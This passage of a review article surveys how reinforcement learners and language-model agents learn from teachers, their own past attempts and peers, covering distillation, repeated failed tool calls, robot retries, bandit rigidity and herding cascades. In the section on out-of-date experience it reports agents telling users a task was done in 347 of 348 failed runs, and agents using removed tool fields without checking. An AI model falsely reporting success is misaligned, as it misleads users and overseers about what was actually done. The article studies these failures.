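The algorithm then leaves each teacher out of the calculation wherever the learner's estimated value exceeds that teacher's. If the learner is best everywhere, training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

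Five networks estimate each policy's value. If they disagree too much, the algorithm uses the learner's estimate instead of the highest one. It favors teachers more when choosing who should complete a practice run, comparing the top of each teacher's plausible range with the bottom of the learner's. A teacher valued at 50, give or take 5, would therefore take over from a learner valued at 53, give or take 4. This gathers more information about teachers that might still be useful, but it also gives a failing teacher extra chances.

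The method outperformed five alternatives on all eight simulated tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. On a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, it earned 645 points with three teachers of different strengths and less than 600 with any one of them. On another task, the researchers tracked which policy supplied the highest value and found that the learner gradually replaced its teachers.

Comparing values would expose the teacher that always presses the worthless button, but it can overrate a teacher with hidden information. Suppose the three risky doors from the earlier example are at the end of a corridor, and the coded door is outside it. The teacher would earn 2 by entering the corridor, so a learner that looks one step ahead values the corridor at 2 and the coded door at 1. The learner enters the corridor and then has to guess which door to open. Cheng and colleagues' method can reduce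 this problem by counting the learner's actual rewards over more steps, but this slows learning. Their guarantee assumes that teacher and learner see the same state. ADVISOR doesn't require that assumption, but it also doesn't compare how much reward the teacher and learner would earn.

### Language models that imitate only when they fail

Developers also train language models to reason by having them imitate expert solutions, often written by a stronger model, and practise by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (Lv, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard schedule as imitation followed by reinforcement learning. *UFT* (2025) uses a gradual schedule that starts with hints taken from worked solutions and moves smoothly to reward alone.

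An expert solution is most useful when the model can't solve a question at all. The usual reinforcement-learning method has the model attempt a question several times and compares each attempt's score with the average. If every attempt fails, none scores above average and the model learns nothing from that question.

Lv and colleagues choose between imitation and reward separately for each question. The model makes eight attempts, and $P$ is the share that are correct. If $P$ is at or below a threshold, the model imitates the expert solution, and otherwise it learns from its own attempts. The threshold was zero for the Qwen models they trained and two out of eight for a weaker Llama model.

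A Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 52.7 per cent on six mathematics tests when trained with this rule. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning averaged 46.5 per cent, imitation alone 44.5 and reinforcement learning alone 43.1. On a set of 500 problems, the model trained with this rule solved 58 that the model trained only with reinforcement learning missed, and missed 15 that the other model solved.

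Eight attempts give only a rough measure of ability. A model that solves a question one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43 per cent of the time. The algorithm will then have the model imitate an expert on a question it could have learned from on its own.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, limit imitation to the hardest questions because it made their model fail some questions that it had previously answered correctly, which didn't happen with reinforcement learning. Their method collects expert solutions only for questions that the model fails on every attempt, and pauses reinforcement learning for a step of imitation when it has enough of them. On a different set of tests, it averaged 52.6 per cent, compared with about 51 per cent for imitation followed by reinforcement learning. It needed fewer than 9,000 expert solutions, while one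 version of that sequence used 46,000.

In further tests, imitating at fixed intervals worked less well, and so did imitating on easier questions. Imitating after every step of reinforcement learning made the model's performance collapse. These comparisons are good evidence against a uniform schedule, at least for mathematics and models of this size.

Both methods respond to the learner's failures on the assumption that the teacher will do better. Ma and colleagues check this by discarding expert solutions with wrong final answers. The switching rule of Lv and colleagues has no such check. It matters because the questions a student can't solve are probably also those its teacher most often gets wrong. Suppose a teacher is right on 95 per cent of ordinary questions but only 60 per cent of the hardest. A student that imitated it only on the hardest questions, without a filter, would copy wrong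 solutions 40 per cent of the time.

*SRFT* (2025) instead reduces the weight on imitation when the model is less sure what to write, to protect the model from expert text that is very unlike its own. People and animals tend to do the opposite and copy more when they are uncertain. Lv and colleagues' reconstruction of the method averaged 44.2 per cent, well below the 52.7 per cent for their own rule.

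### Learning beyond the teacher

A student can also write its own answers and have a teacher grade them. In on-policy distillation, the teacher grades every token, which is a word or part of a word, by how much more likely it was to write that token than the student was. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, extend this so that the student can overtake its teacher. Their grade for token $y_t$ is

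$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}+(\lambda-1)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{reference}}(y_t)}$$

The reference is usually the student as it was before training. When $\lambda=1$, the second term disappears and the student is trained to match the teacher. When $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the student is trained to differ from the reference in the same direction as the teacher, but by more. If the reference chooses a good step 20 per cent of the time and the teacher chooses it 80 per cent of the time, a $\lambda$ of 1.25 gives the student a target of 89 per cent.

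Yang and colleagues first made a teacher by training a copy of the student with reinforcement learning. The teacher averaged 46.0 per cent on four mathematics tests. A student trained to match it scored 46.5, and one trained with $\lambda=1.25$ scored 48.0. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9. Raising $\lambda$ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower the score.

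Outperforming a much larger teacher is harder. With a teacher that scored 59.7 per cent, the same method raised a smaller student's score from 42.6 to 45.3 per cent, which was better than ordinary distillation but still far below the teacher's score.

The formula doesn't include task rewards, and *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) also runs the method without them when using it for comparison. Going beyond the teacher works if the teacher's differences from the reference are mostly improvements, as they should be after successful reinforcement learning. But the formula also amplifies any error the teacher makes more often than the reference. If the teacher makes an error 20 per cent of the time and the reference makes it 5 per cent, the student is trained to make it 27 per cent of the time.

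Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested which of a teacher's errors a student picks up. They trained teachers to end a list one item early in about a fifth of their answers, an error the students almost never made before distillation. They compared two kinds of on-policy distillation. Forward KL, which trains the student to make the choices the teacher would make at each point in the student's own answer, raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points within 42 training steps. Reverse KL, in which the teacher grades only what the student writes, as in Yang's method, raised it by less than 0.05 points.

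Under reverse KL, the size of each update depends on how often the student already makes the choice. If $p$ is the student's chance of making the error and $q$ is the teacher's, the push on the student's log-odds is roughly proportional to

$$p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

whereas under forward KL it is proportional to $q-p$. For a teacher that errs 20 per cent of the time and a student that errs 0.07 per cent of the time, the push is almost 50 times weaker under reverse KL. Li and colleagues confirmed that its size matters by strengthening the update only at the point where the error occurs, after which the students learned the error. The formula predicts the direction of change better than its speed.

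This protection doesn't depend on whether the teacher's habit is harmful, so it should slow the learning of a useful habit just as much. It is also temporary. With five times as much training, three of eight runs with one student model picked up the error under reverse KL. When that student already made the error in about one answer in 900 before training, it reached at least half the teacher's error rate within the original 42 steps. Testing only each model's most likely answer could miss the inherited error, because it appeared in only some of the sampled answers.

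Adding rewards for finished answers could help a student unlearn errors that lower its score. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) trains agents on both these rewards and grades from several teachers, partly because a teacher can grade the early steps of a long task before anyone knows the result. Whether these rewards correct a particular error depends on what the final score measures. For example, stopping a list early would lower the score if the check counts the items, but not if it only confirms that the list is readable.

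## Do language models keep copying examples that have failed?

A student model that inherits its teacher's error stores it in its weights, but a language model can also repeat a mistake that appears only in its context. The demonstrator is then a piece of text, often a record of what the agent itself has just done. Unlike a live demonstrator, this text receives no rewards while the model reads it, and if the model wrote the text, it is copying a demonstrator no more skilled than itself. To stop copying, the model still needs a sign that the demonstrated action doesn't work and something else to try.

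Copying is also harder to identify when an agent's demonstrator is its own past behavior. An agent that repeats a mistake may be copying the record of its earlier attempts, or it may not know what went wrong and reach the same wrong conclusion again. Changing what stays in the context should help if the agent is copying, but an agent that has misdiagnosed the failure needs better information about the cause.

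### Repeating a call that just failed

Agents act by writing tool calls, short commands to other software, such as a request to look up a contact. When a call fails, the program that runs the agent usually adds the call and its error message to the context and lets the model continue. *Feedback That Backfires* tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights and found that this record made all of them more likely to write the failed call again.

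The study separated the effect of the call being there from the effect of its being marked as a failure. To do this, it replaced the error message with a neutral note that the call had been recorded. If $C$ is the context before the attempt and $a$ is the failed call, then

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{P(a\mid C)}=\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{neutral})}{P(a\mid C)}+\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{P(a\mid C,a,\text{neutral})}$$

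The left side is the total change. The first term on the right is the effect of the call being present, and the second is the effect of marking it as failed. For the smallest model, SmolLM2-135M, the averages were

$$23.92=21.69+2.23$$

The total is large because it is summed over every token in the call. It averages 1.21 per token, which makes each token about 3.4 times as likely as before. The presence of the call accounts for 91 per cent of the total. The second term would be negative if the model learned from the error message, but here it is positive, perhaps because the message mentions the tool and its arguments again. When models repaired faulty programs, the second term was slightly negative, so they did learn something from the errors, but far too little to cancel the effect of having the faulty program in the context.

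The correct call shares most of its tokens with the failed one, so it became more likely too, but only by 11.34. When the study compared four possible calls, SmolLM2-135M's probability of choosing the failed one rose from 14 to 88 per cent.

Telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change this probability, and neither did a longer error message that named the correct argument. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect.

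Deleting failed attempts from the record made a model with half a billion weights repeat them more often when it acted freely on 24 tasks. Exact repeats of earlier failures made up 31 per cent of its failed calls when the failures stayed in the record and 80 per cent when they were deleted. The model always wrote its most likely next token, so when deletion restored an earlier context, it made the same call again without copying anything. Blocking the exact text of failed calls cut repetition to 8 per cent, but the model solved no more tasks, apparently because it had no better calls to make.

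Clearing the context can help a model that chooses its tokens with some randomness. Wan, Cao and colleagues tested this on eight kinds of task in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026). Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, averaged 54.4 points when it kept its whole history and 68.9 when the program periodically removed all but the latest exchange. They also found that each token in a new reply drew heavily on tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. Copying would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that copying lowered the scores.

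### Experience that has gone out of date

A record of success can also mislead an agent if the world has changed. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, built simple calendar, task-list and mail services, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar listed an event's participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". One group of agents did two similar tasks on the same version, a second group switched versions between tasks, and a third did only the final task. The services accepted outdated calls without returning an error, so an agent that wrote "attendees" in the version that used "guests" created an event with no participants.

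The researchers tested six models, with documentation that either explained the current version fully or left out what certain numbers meant. The table shows how often the agents completed the final task:

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

When documentation is incomplete, these figures imply that experience raises average success unless more than about 48 per cent of tasks come after a change. But the failures are hard to spot, because the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

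Experienced agents rarely checked whether anything had changed. At most 6 per cent searched the documentation before acting, and about half failed even when the tool definition already in their context listed the new field. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition and used it anyway, writing, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." The success rate of agents with out-of-date experience fell from 46 per cent after one earlier task to 26 per cent after ten.

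Most simple remedies did little. A notice that the service had been updated raised success from 46 to 50 per cent. An instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, to check the documentation lowered success to 29 per cent. When the same instruction came with the request, success rose to 99 per cent with complete documentation but stayed at 25 per cent with incomplete documentation. Having agents look at the stored result and correct any mismatch was the most dependable remedy. It raised success to 91 per cent with complete documentation and 69 per cent with incomplete documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls as the task needed with valid experience.

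Sticklebacks relied less on their own knowledge of a feeder once that knowledge was a week old, but even a dated update notice had little effect on these agents. Animals also usually get a signal when a technique stops working, as when a monkey gets no food, but these agents received the same reply whether or not the call had worked. When agents made an outdated call and then looked at the result, they corrected the call in 94 of 97 runs. Most of the agents that left an outdated call uncorrected never saw that it had failed.

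When the service showed the stored result after every call, success rose from 45 to 79 per cent. But in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a visibly wrong result and did nothing about it.

### Robots that retry the same mistake

Much more capable models can repeat a choice even after being told that it failed. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models control a simulated robot arm in 40 tasks, each with a hidden trap. In one task, the robot had to take a card from a shelf, but one end of the card was weighted, and the card fell if that end came off first. The models had up to three attempts and could remember the earlier ones. After each attempt, they learned only whether it had succeeded.

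GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest models tested, failed with the weighted end of the card, then slid the same end out again in 10 of 11 retries. In another task, one of the boxes to be stacked was an empty carton that collapsed under weight. Across four models, 15 of 17 attempts that followed a collapse ended in another collapse. In a third task, no agent removed a box's nearly invisible lid in 36 attempts. Agents tended to adjust their speed or position slightly, as if the plan were sound and only the movement had gone wrong.

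Xie and colleagues chose these tasks to illustrate persistence, so the repeat rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 50 per cent of the time on its first attempt and 87 per cent within three attempts.

New agents that knew the hidden cause succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of runs on the card, carton and lid tasks and a fourth one, though each figure comes from only four to nine runs. A larger comparison used eight tasks with hidden shapes or physical properties. The researchers took cases in which each model had failed its first attempt and gave new agents increasing amounts of information about the failure. The table shows how often those agents succeeded on a single retry:

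| Information given | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| How far it fell short | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| The hidden cause as well | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| A working repair as well | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Information about the cause made the biggest difference for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and a large difference for GPT-6 Astra. With that information, the two stronger models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could usually carry out a repair. Sonnet 5.5 also had trouble with the movements and often failed even with the information.

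### Staying after a loss

In a simpler experiment, models rarely switched choices after a loss, even though the context listed all their earlier choices and results. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model choose between two planets that might hold gold, in runs of 100 rounds. When the models always wrote their most likely token, they switched planets after only 1 to 10 per cent of losses.

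Staying with the same planet was not necessarily a mistake. In one version, both planets gave a reward 25 per cent of the time, so switching was no better. In the other, one planet gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, and the models chose the better planet in at least 95 per cent of rounds. Neither version included a good planet that later became a bad one, which is the case that matters most for a failing demonstrator.

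The learning model that Wang and colleagues fitted to the choices, which works much like the one used for the capuchins, gives an idea of what might happen then. In the version with a better planet, each result moved a planet's estimated value 17 to 33 per cent of the way towards the latest payoff, and the language models almost always chose the planet with the higher estimate. Suppose the estimate is 0.75 for the usual planet and zero for one the model has never tried. The chance of switching is then about 2 per cent. If the usual planet stops giving rewards and the learning rate is 0.2, that chance rises to 23 per cent after five losses in a row and 40 per cent after ten. In the sphere game, an agent that slow to leave its guide would collect many penalties.

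Adding randomness made Gemini-2.5 switch after 51 per cent of losses, but also after 32 per cent of wins. Its rewards fell from 74 to 50 per run.

### Wrong examples in prompts

Earlier research on this problem mostly used prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels, such as a hostile review marked positive. Some early experiments found that even random labels made little difference. But Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found that wrong examples caused accuracy to fall in the later layers of the network. They identified components in those layers that copy false answers from the examples, and disabling these components reduced the effect. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) warns that disabling them could also damage useful abilities. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't learn reversed labels,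 but *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found that an eight-billion-parameter model learned them on some tasks when it reasoned step by step.

More recent models are still vulnerable. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026) tested models that choose from a list of options and were given labelled examples similar to each question. When 30 per cent of the labels in the example pool were plausible but wrong, accuracy fell by 7.0 percentage points in one model and by an average of 12.6 points in six others. Wrong labels reduced accuracy more when they all gave the same wrong answer than when they gave several different ones. The sphere-visiting agent likewise coped better with a noisy guide than with a consistently wrong one.

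In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts in which every example followed the same false rule, such as a pseudoscientific claim about physics. The prompts included hints that the rule was someone's personal theory or an unsupported revision, then asked a question about the real world. Of the answers that fitted either the facts or the false rule, 55 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted the facts, compared with between 14 and 45 per cent for the other five leading models. Some of the answers that fitted the false rule may reflect a misunderstanding of the task, since examples in a prompt usually show what the user wants.

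The same researchers found that common methods for teaching models to learn from examples made them more likely to follow false rules, lowering the share of factual answers by up to 15 percentage points. Li and colleagues instead trained models to give the true answer whether the examples in the prompt were valid or followed a false rule. Across four models, this raised the share of factual answers by about 9 points on average and also improved learning from valid examples. The method resembles the proposal to train the sphere-visiting agent with both good and bad experts.

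### Copying or misdiagnosis?

Copying best explains the behaviour of the smallest models. In those with fewer than two billion weights, removing the text of a failed call helped a great deal, but explaining the failure did not. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Google's Gemma2 models a list of past actions and rewards in which one action was repeated many times. The model with two billion weights chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low, while the model with 27 billion did so 14 per cent of the time. The larger model's main fault was settling too early on the best of the few actions it had tried.

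Larger models still copy in some ways. In *Feedback That Backfires*, the larger model in each family was less prone to repeat a failed call only because it copied less, not because it made better use of the error message. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over 100 turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of their earlier turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more mistakes the models made, and this was true even of models with more than 200 billion weights. The models seem to have continued a pattern of making mistakes; they weren't repeating a particular answer. Nothing in the record marked the inserted answers as wrong.

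Training a model to reason before it answers may help more than making it larger. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models trained to do this with reinforcement learning were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. They suggest that training on success weakens the habit of continuing a pattern. The models may instead have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers.

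Misdiagnosis explains the results of the robot experiments, whose agents used high reasoning effort, better than copying does. If copying had been the main problem, remembering failed attempts should have made those agents worse. Instead, GPT-6 Astra succeeded within three attempts 86 per cent of the time when it kept its history and 62 per cent when a new agent made each retry. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 79 and 58 per cent. The agents generally learned from their records but kept repeating certain choices whose effects they didn't understand.

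The evidence from the out-of-date tools is less clear. The experienced agents copied details that the task left open, such as the format of an event's start time. They also copied good habits. When Xu and colleagues gave them a hand-written history that included checking the result, 84 per cent checked their results, compared with 30 per cent of agents given their own history, and success rose from 46 to 88 per cent. But many agents wrote that they already knew how to use the tool, which suggests that they judged checking unnecessary. The researchers say they have not established the mechanism.

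The contrast between small and frontier models also rests on very different tasks. *LEAF* gave the hidden cause to new agents, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would be enough for an agent whose context was still full of its own failed attempts. One result suggests that instructions can help such an agent. Xie and colleagues told GPT-6.1-Sol to test its assumptions with small movements, recheck finished steps and change at least one important physical choice on every retry. The model kept its history, and its success within three attempts rose from 75 to 90 per cent.

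## Do language-model agents copy the peers who do best?

The robot agents that Xie and colleagues tested could learn only from their own failures. An agent that works beside others can also see what they tried and what they earned, so it could replace a failing choice without working out why it failed. To test whether language models do this, an experiment has to let them choose whom to copy. Some simulations don't, such as the one in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), where a rule makes less successful users imitate more successful ones.

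### Ten agents and 25 options

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) left the decision to the models. They adapted the tournament that Rendell and colleagues ran, and gave ten copies of a model 100 rounds to earn as much as they could from 25 options. Each option had a fixed average payoff, with some noise on every try. Most options were poor and a few were very good.

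In each round, an agent could look at one peer's latest choice and payoff before making its own choice. Looking took up a whole round in the tournament, but here it only used tokens. An agent had 4,096 tokens per round for all its reasoning, and it earned nothing if it ran out before choosing. Each agent kept only its own reward.

To check that watching peers could help at all, the researchers wrote a program that uses no language model. It relies on a standard rule called the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which gives each option the score

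$$\text{score}=\bar{r}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the option's average payoff so far, $n$ is how often the program has tried it, and $N$ is the number of tries across all options. The second term is a bonus for options the program knows little about. After 40 tries, an option with an average of 2 over 20 tries scores about 2.6, and one with an average of 1.2 over two tries scores about 3.1, so the program tries the second one again.

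The social version applies the rule twice, first to decide which peer to consult, if any, and then to choose an option. It earned 25.7 points more over the 100 rounds than the solo version, mainly because it found good options sooner. It kept this advantage when payoffs changed every 25 rounds, but the researchers reset both programs' estimates at each change, so neither had to detect that its information was out of date.

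The language models did not benefit in this way. Agents that could watch peers earned less reward per token than solo agents running the same model: 30 per cent less with Qwen3-14B, 42 per cent less with Ministral-3-14B and 52 per cent less with GPT-OSS-20B. Only the GPT-OSS drop was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much in total as they did alone but tended to use more tokens. GPT-OSS also earned less in total, about 236 points versus 298 alone, though with only eight runs that difference could be chance.

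### Good copies and too little searching

GPT-OSS did not fall behind by copying bad options. Jha and colleagues looked at cases in which an agent that had found at least one option itself chose one it had learned from a peer. In 93 per cent of them, the copied option had a higher true average than the best the agent had found alone.

The problem was that the agents copied instead of searching. Once they could see a good option, they gathered on it and left most others untried, so the group used far fewer options than ten solo agents did. Qwen's agents also used fewer for much of the run. In Rogers' model, copiers crowd out individual learners in much the same way.

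Beating one's own best discovery is also a fairly low standard. When an agent has tried two options alone, the better one is worth 1.5 on average, while the best of 25 averages about 3.8. An agent that copied an option worth 2.5 would count as copying well, yet it would get only about two-thirds of the value of the best option.

Qwen's agents also sometimes reasoned for so long about whether and whom to watch that they ran out of tokens before acting. They completed a choice in 81 per cent of rounds, compared with 98 per cent when they worked alone.

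Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately, and applied the same fixes to solo agents to keep the comparison fair. Reserving half the tokens for the choice raised Qwen's completion rate by almost 20 percentage points. To force more searching, on a random 15 per cent of turns they blocked agents from watching peers and made them try an option they had neither used nor seen. GPT-OSS's agents then spread their choices more widely.

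Neither fix made social agents reliably better than solo ones. Forced searching raised Ministral's reward by about 1.0 point per round when its agents worked alone, but by only 0.3 when they could watch peers. The social agents also failed to finish their turns more often than before. Jha and colleagues conclude that agents also need to be able to weigh what peers have found against what they have found themselves. The experiment doesn't show what both fixes would do together.

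A narrower search does not always lower earnings. In another version, with practically unlimited options, all three models made fewer discoveries of their own when they could watch peers, but GPT-OSS still earned 0.82 more points per round (standard error 0.47). This gain shrank to 0.05 when payoffs changed every 25 rounds and disappeared when they changed every 10. Watching peers may have helped the agents find a good option quickly but not replace it after payoffs changed.

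### Sharing written skills

In the second main experiment, agents could improve what they copied. Each agent kept a library of skill files, which are written instructions that a model reads before it attempts a task. Answers to the tasks had to meet several exact requirements at once. Over 49 rounds, agents in groups of five could revise a file, test one, do nothing, or copy the file a peer had just used and see its training score. Jha and colleagues used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and measured the results on 200 tasks the agents had not practised on.

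With the same number of tokens, watching peers raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points for GPT-OSS and 1.0 for GLM, and either gain could be chance. GLM agents that watched peers improved sooner, but solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS agents that watched peers ended at about the same accuracy as solo agents but used a third fewer tokens, partly because an agent that copies a file doesn't have to run the tests that a new revision needs.

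GLM's agents watched peers in only 8 per cent of rounds, mostly early ones, while GPT-OSS's did so in 36 per cent. To test whether early copying explained GLM's quick start, the researchers gave every agent four looks at its peers, either all in the first ten rounds or spread over the whole run. With GLM, spreading out the looks led to final accuracy 2.4 points higher than taking them early and 3.0 points higher than learning alone. Peers had less to offer at the start, when about 21 per cent of the files that agents copied were still the one everybody had begun with, compared with 4 per cent when the looks were spread out.

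Both models mostly watched the peers at the top of the list rather than seeking out the most successful ones. The peers at the top scored no better than the others, and the order of the list never changed, so the agents may have been responding to position. Choosing peers well might not have helped much, though. When a simple program decided whether to revise or copy, picking peers at random worked about as well as picking them by UCB, perhaps because copying had left all the peers with similar scores.

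By the end, all five GPT-OSS agents were using files descended from a single early revision, compared with nearly five early revisions in solo groups. The files in GLM's groups descended from 2.3 on average. If the single GPT-OSS ancestor contained a flaw that the training tests missed, all five agents could inherit it, and none would have a peer with a different approach to compare with.

### Sixteen agents on a grid

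In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had 16 copies of GPT-OSS-120B search a 101-by-101 grid for 15 rounds. Each cell had a hidden payoff of up to 100. The payoff landscape had one highest peak and, in the harder versions, several lower ones. Each agent could see every cell its three neighbours had tried and the payoff at each.

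The researchers compared these agents with people who played the same game in an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts. They also built two Bayesian search programs. These programs use their own and their neighbours' results to estimate the whole landscape, then choose a cell that looks promising or informative.

In 7,677 of 7,680 cases, an agent's first choice was the exact centre of the grid, so 16 agents learned only what one could have learned alone from their first choices. Adding a sentence that told agents to pick their first cell at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, more than three times the largest effect of changing who could see whom.

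He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it was within three cells of any neighbour's previous choice. They then correlated how often each individual copied with how much it earned. A correlation of one would mean that payoffs rose in perfect step with copying, and zero would mean no such link.

| Searchers | Choices that counted as copying | Correlation between copying and payoff | Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 |
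|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, default | 77% | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Language model, random start | 86% | 0.42 | 62–76% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | Different landscapes |
| Bayesian programs | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |

The ranges in the last column mostly reflect how difficult the landscape is. He et al. conclude that the language model tends to copy its neighbours' positions, largely regardless of what they earn.

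### Is the copying well aimed?

The two studies seem to disagree. In the first, copying nearly always led GPT-OSS to something better than it had found alone, while in the second, copying had little to do with earnings. The choice of model probably explains only part of the disagreement, since both results come from GPT-OSS models at medium reasoning effort, though one has 20 billion weights and the other about 120 billion.

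The measures differ more, because the 93 per cent compares a copied option with the copier's own discoveries, while the correlation compares individuals who copy a lot with those who copy less. The correlation can be low even if everyone copies sensibly. For example, if every agent always moves to the cell of its highest-scoring neighbour, one group may gather on the main peak, worth 100, and another on a lower peak, worth 80. Agents in both groups copy almost all the time, so how much an agent copies barely predicts its score, even though each agent followed the best neighbour it could see.

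The same measure may make the Bayesian programs look better than they are. They usually find the main peak, where an agent earns a lot and is counted as copying because it has neighbours close by. An agent that is still searching typically earns less and copies less. This pattern alone would produce a high correlation between earnings and copying.

The grid study counts some behaviour as copying that isn't. An agent that stays where it is beside a neighbour counts as copying in every round. An agent whose second choice is close to the centre also counts as copying, because all 16 agents had independently started there. The correlation rose to 0.42 when agents started at random. This could be because the shared start had distorted it, but the random start may also have given agents better neighbours to copy.

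The benefit of copying also differs between the tasks. In the bandit experiment, an agent copies a peer's option exactly and can expect the same average payoff. On the grid, a cell three steps from a peak can have a lower payoff than the peak.

The low correlation is therefore weak evidence that language models ignore their peers' payoffs. A better measure would be how often agents that move towards a neighbour pick the one with the highest payoff. He and colleagues have published their data, so others could calculate this.

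All the studies found that groups of language models stop searching too soon. By the last round on the grid, two agents were on average only two or three cells apart, compared with ten for people. If all the agents have gathered in one place and it stops yielding rewards, they have no better example to copy.

### Settling on one peer too early

Agents can also choose a peer on very little evidence and then stop checking. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had an agent give 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the agent saw a running record of both. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually committed to one peer within a few rounds, and in many runs they chose the less accurate one.

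Choosing the worse peer is an easy mistake here, since even an agent that tried each peer 25 times would rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time. An agent that used only the worse peer would get five fewer answers right out of 50, on average. The more serious fault is that the agents stopped comparing peers, so they might not notice if a good peer later got worse.

In a harder test with four different models, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions, though all its peers were much weaker than it was. Asking agents to balance trying new peers with using good ones did not reliably fix this. When ten agents each held different documents, those given this instruction did worse than agents that picked peers at random, and a program based on UCB did better than both.

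Models show this habit even without peers. In the planet game that Wang and colleagues used, models almost always chose the same planet first, although the two planets were equally good, and an early win there tended to keep them on it.

### When recommendations become the evidence

In the experiments so far, agents could see what their peers earned. Often, though, an agent sees only what others chose, and its own choice then becomes part of what the next agent sees. When agents follow earlier choices over their own judgement, each follower makes those choices look better supported, and a cascade begins.

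*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. Its design is based on Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. Each agent read 48 titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

For each model, the researchers ran 17 separate worlds. In one, 1,440 agents chose without any information about others. In the other 16, each with 720 agents, the agents could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order ("weak influence"), and eight listed the most recommended songs first ("strong influence").

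Under strong influence, different songs succeeded in different worlds even when the model was the same, so popularity did not simply reflect the model's tastes. A song's share of the recommendations differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two such worlds, which is more than the average song's entire share of 2.1 per cent. The difference was only 0.3 points between random halves of the agents that chose independently.

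The next table compares how strongly a song's eventual share correlated with the model's independent choices and with what the first 30 agents in that world happened to choose. Correlations under weak influence come first, followed by those under strong influence.

| Population | With independent choices | Between the first 30 agents and later ones |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.74, 0.56 | 0.32, 0.72 |
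| Reasoning models | 0.74, 0.69 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49, 0.34 | 0.87, 0.93 |

The choices of the first 30 agents give later agents little information about the 48 songs. If the first 30 chose titles at random, each song would have two or three readers on average, and three or four songs would have none. Later agents still largely repeated the early ranking. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, later agents' choices had a correlation of 0.998 with those of the first 30 agents and 0.12 with the model's independent choices.

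People's choices partly recovered. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab worlds with visible download counts, the second half of the choices matched independent tastes better than the first half. The language models showed no consistent recovery, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. They might still have recovered in a longer run.

The comparison with people is only approximate, because the people listened to songs and chose which to download, while the agents read the lyrics of different songs and made recommendations. The experiment also had no right answers or payoffs, and an agent making recommendations could reasonably treat popularity as a sign of what others like. The agents gave early choices great weight, but the experiment didn't test whether they would follow a crowd that was visibly losing.

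### What starts a cascade

Showing the counts moved every model away from its independent choices, even when the songs were in random order. Putting popular songs first increased this effect in 12 of the 13 models. Letting each agent read 12 songs instead of four reduced the effect in all 13, perhaps because less popular songs then got more readers.

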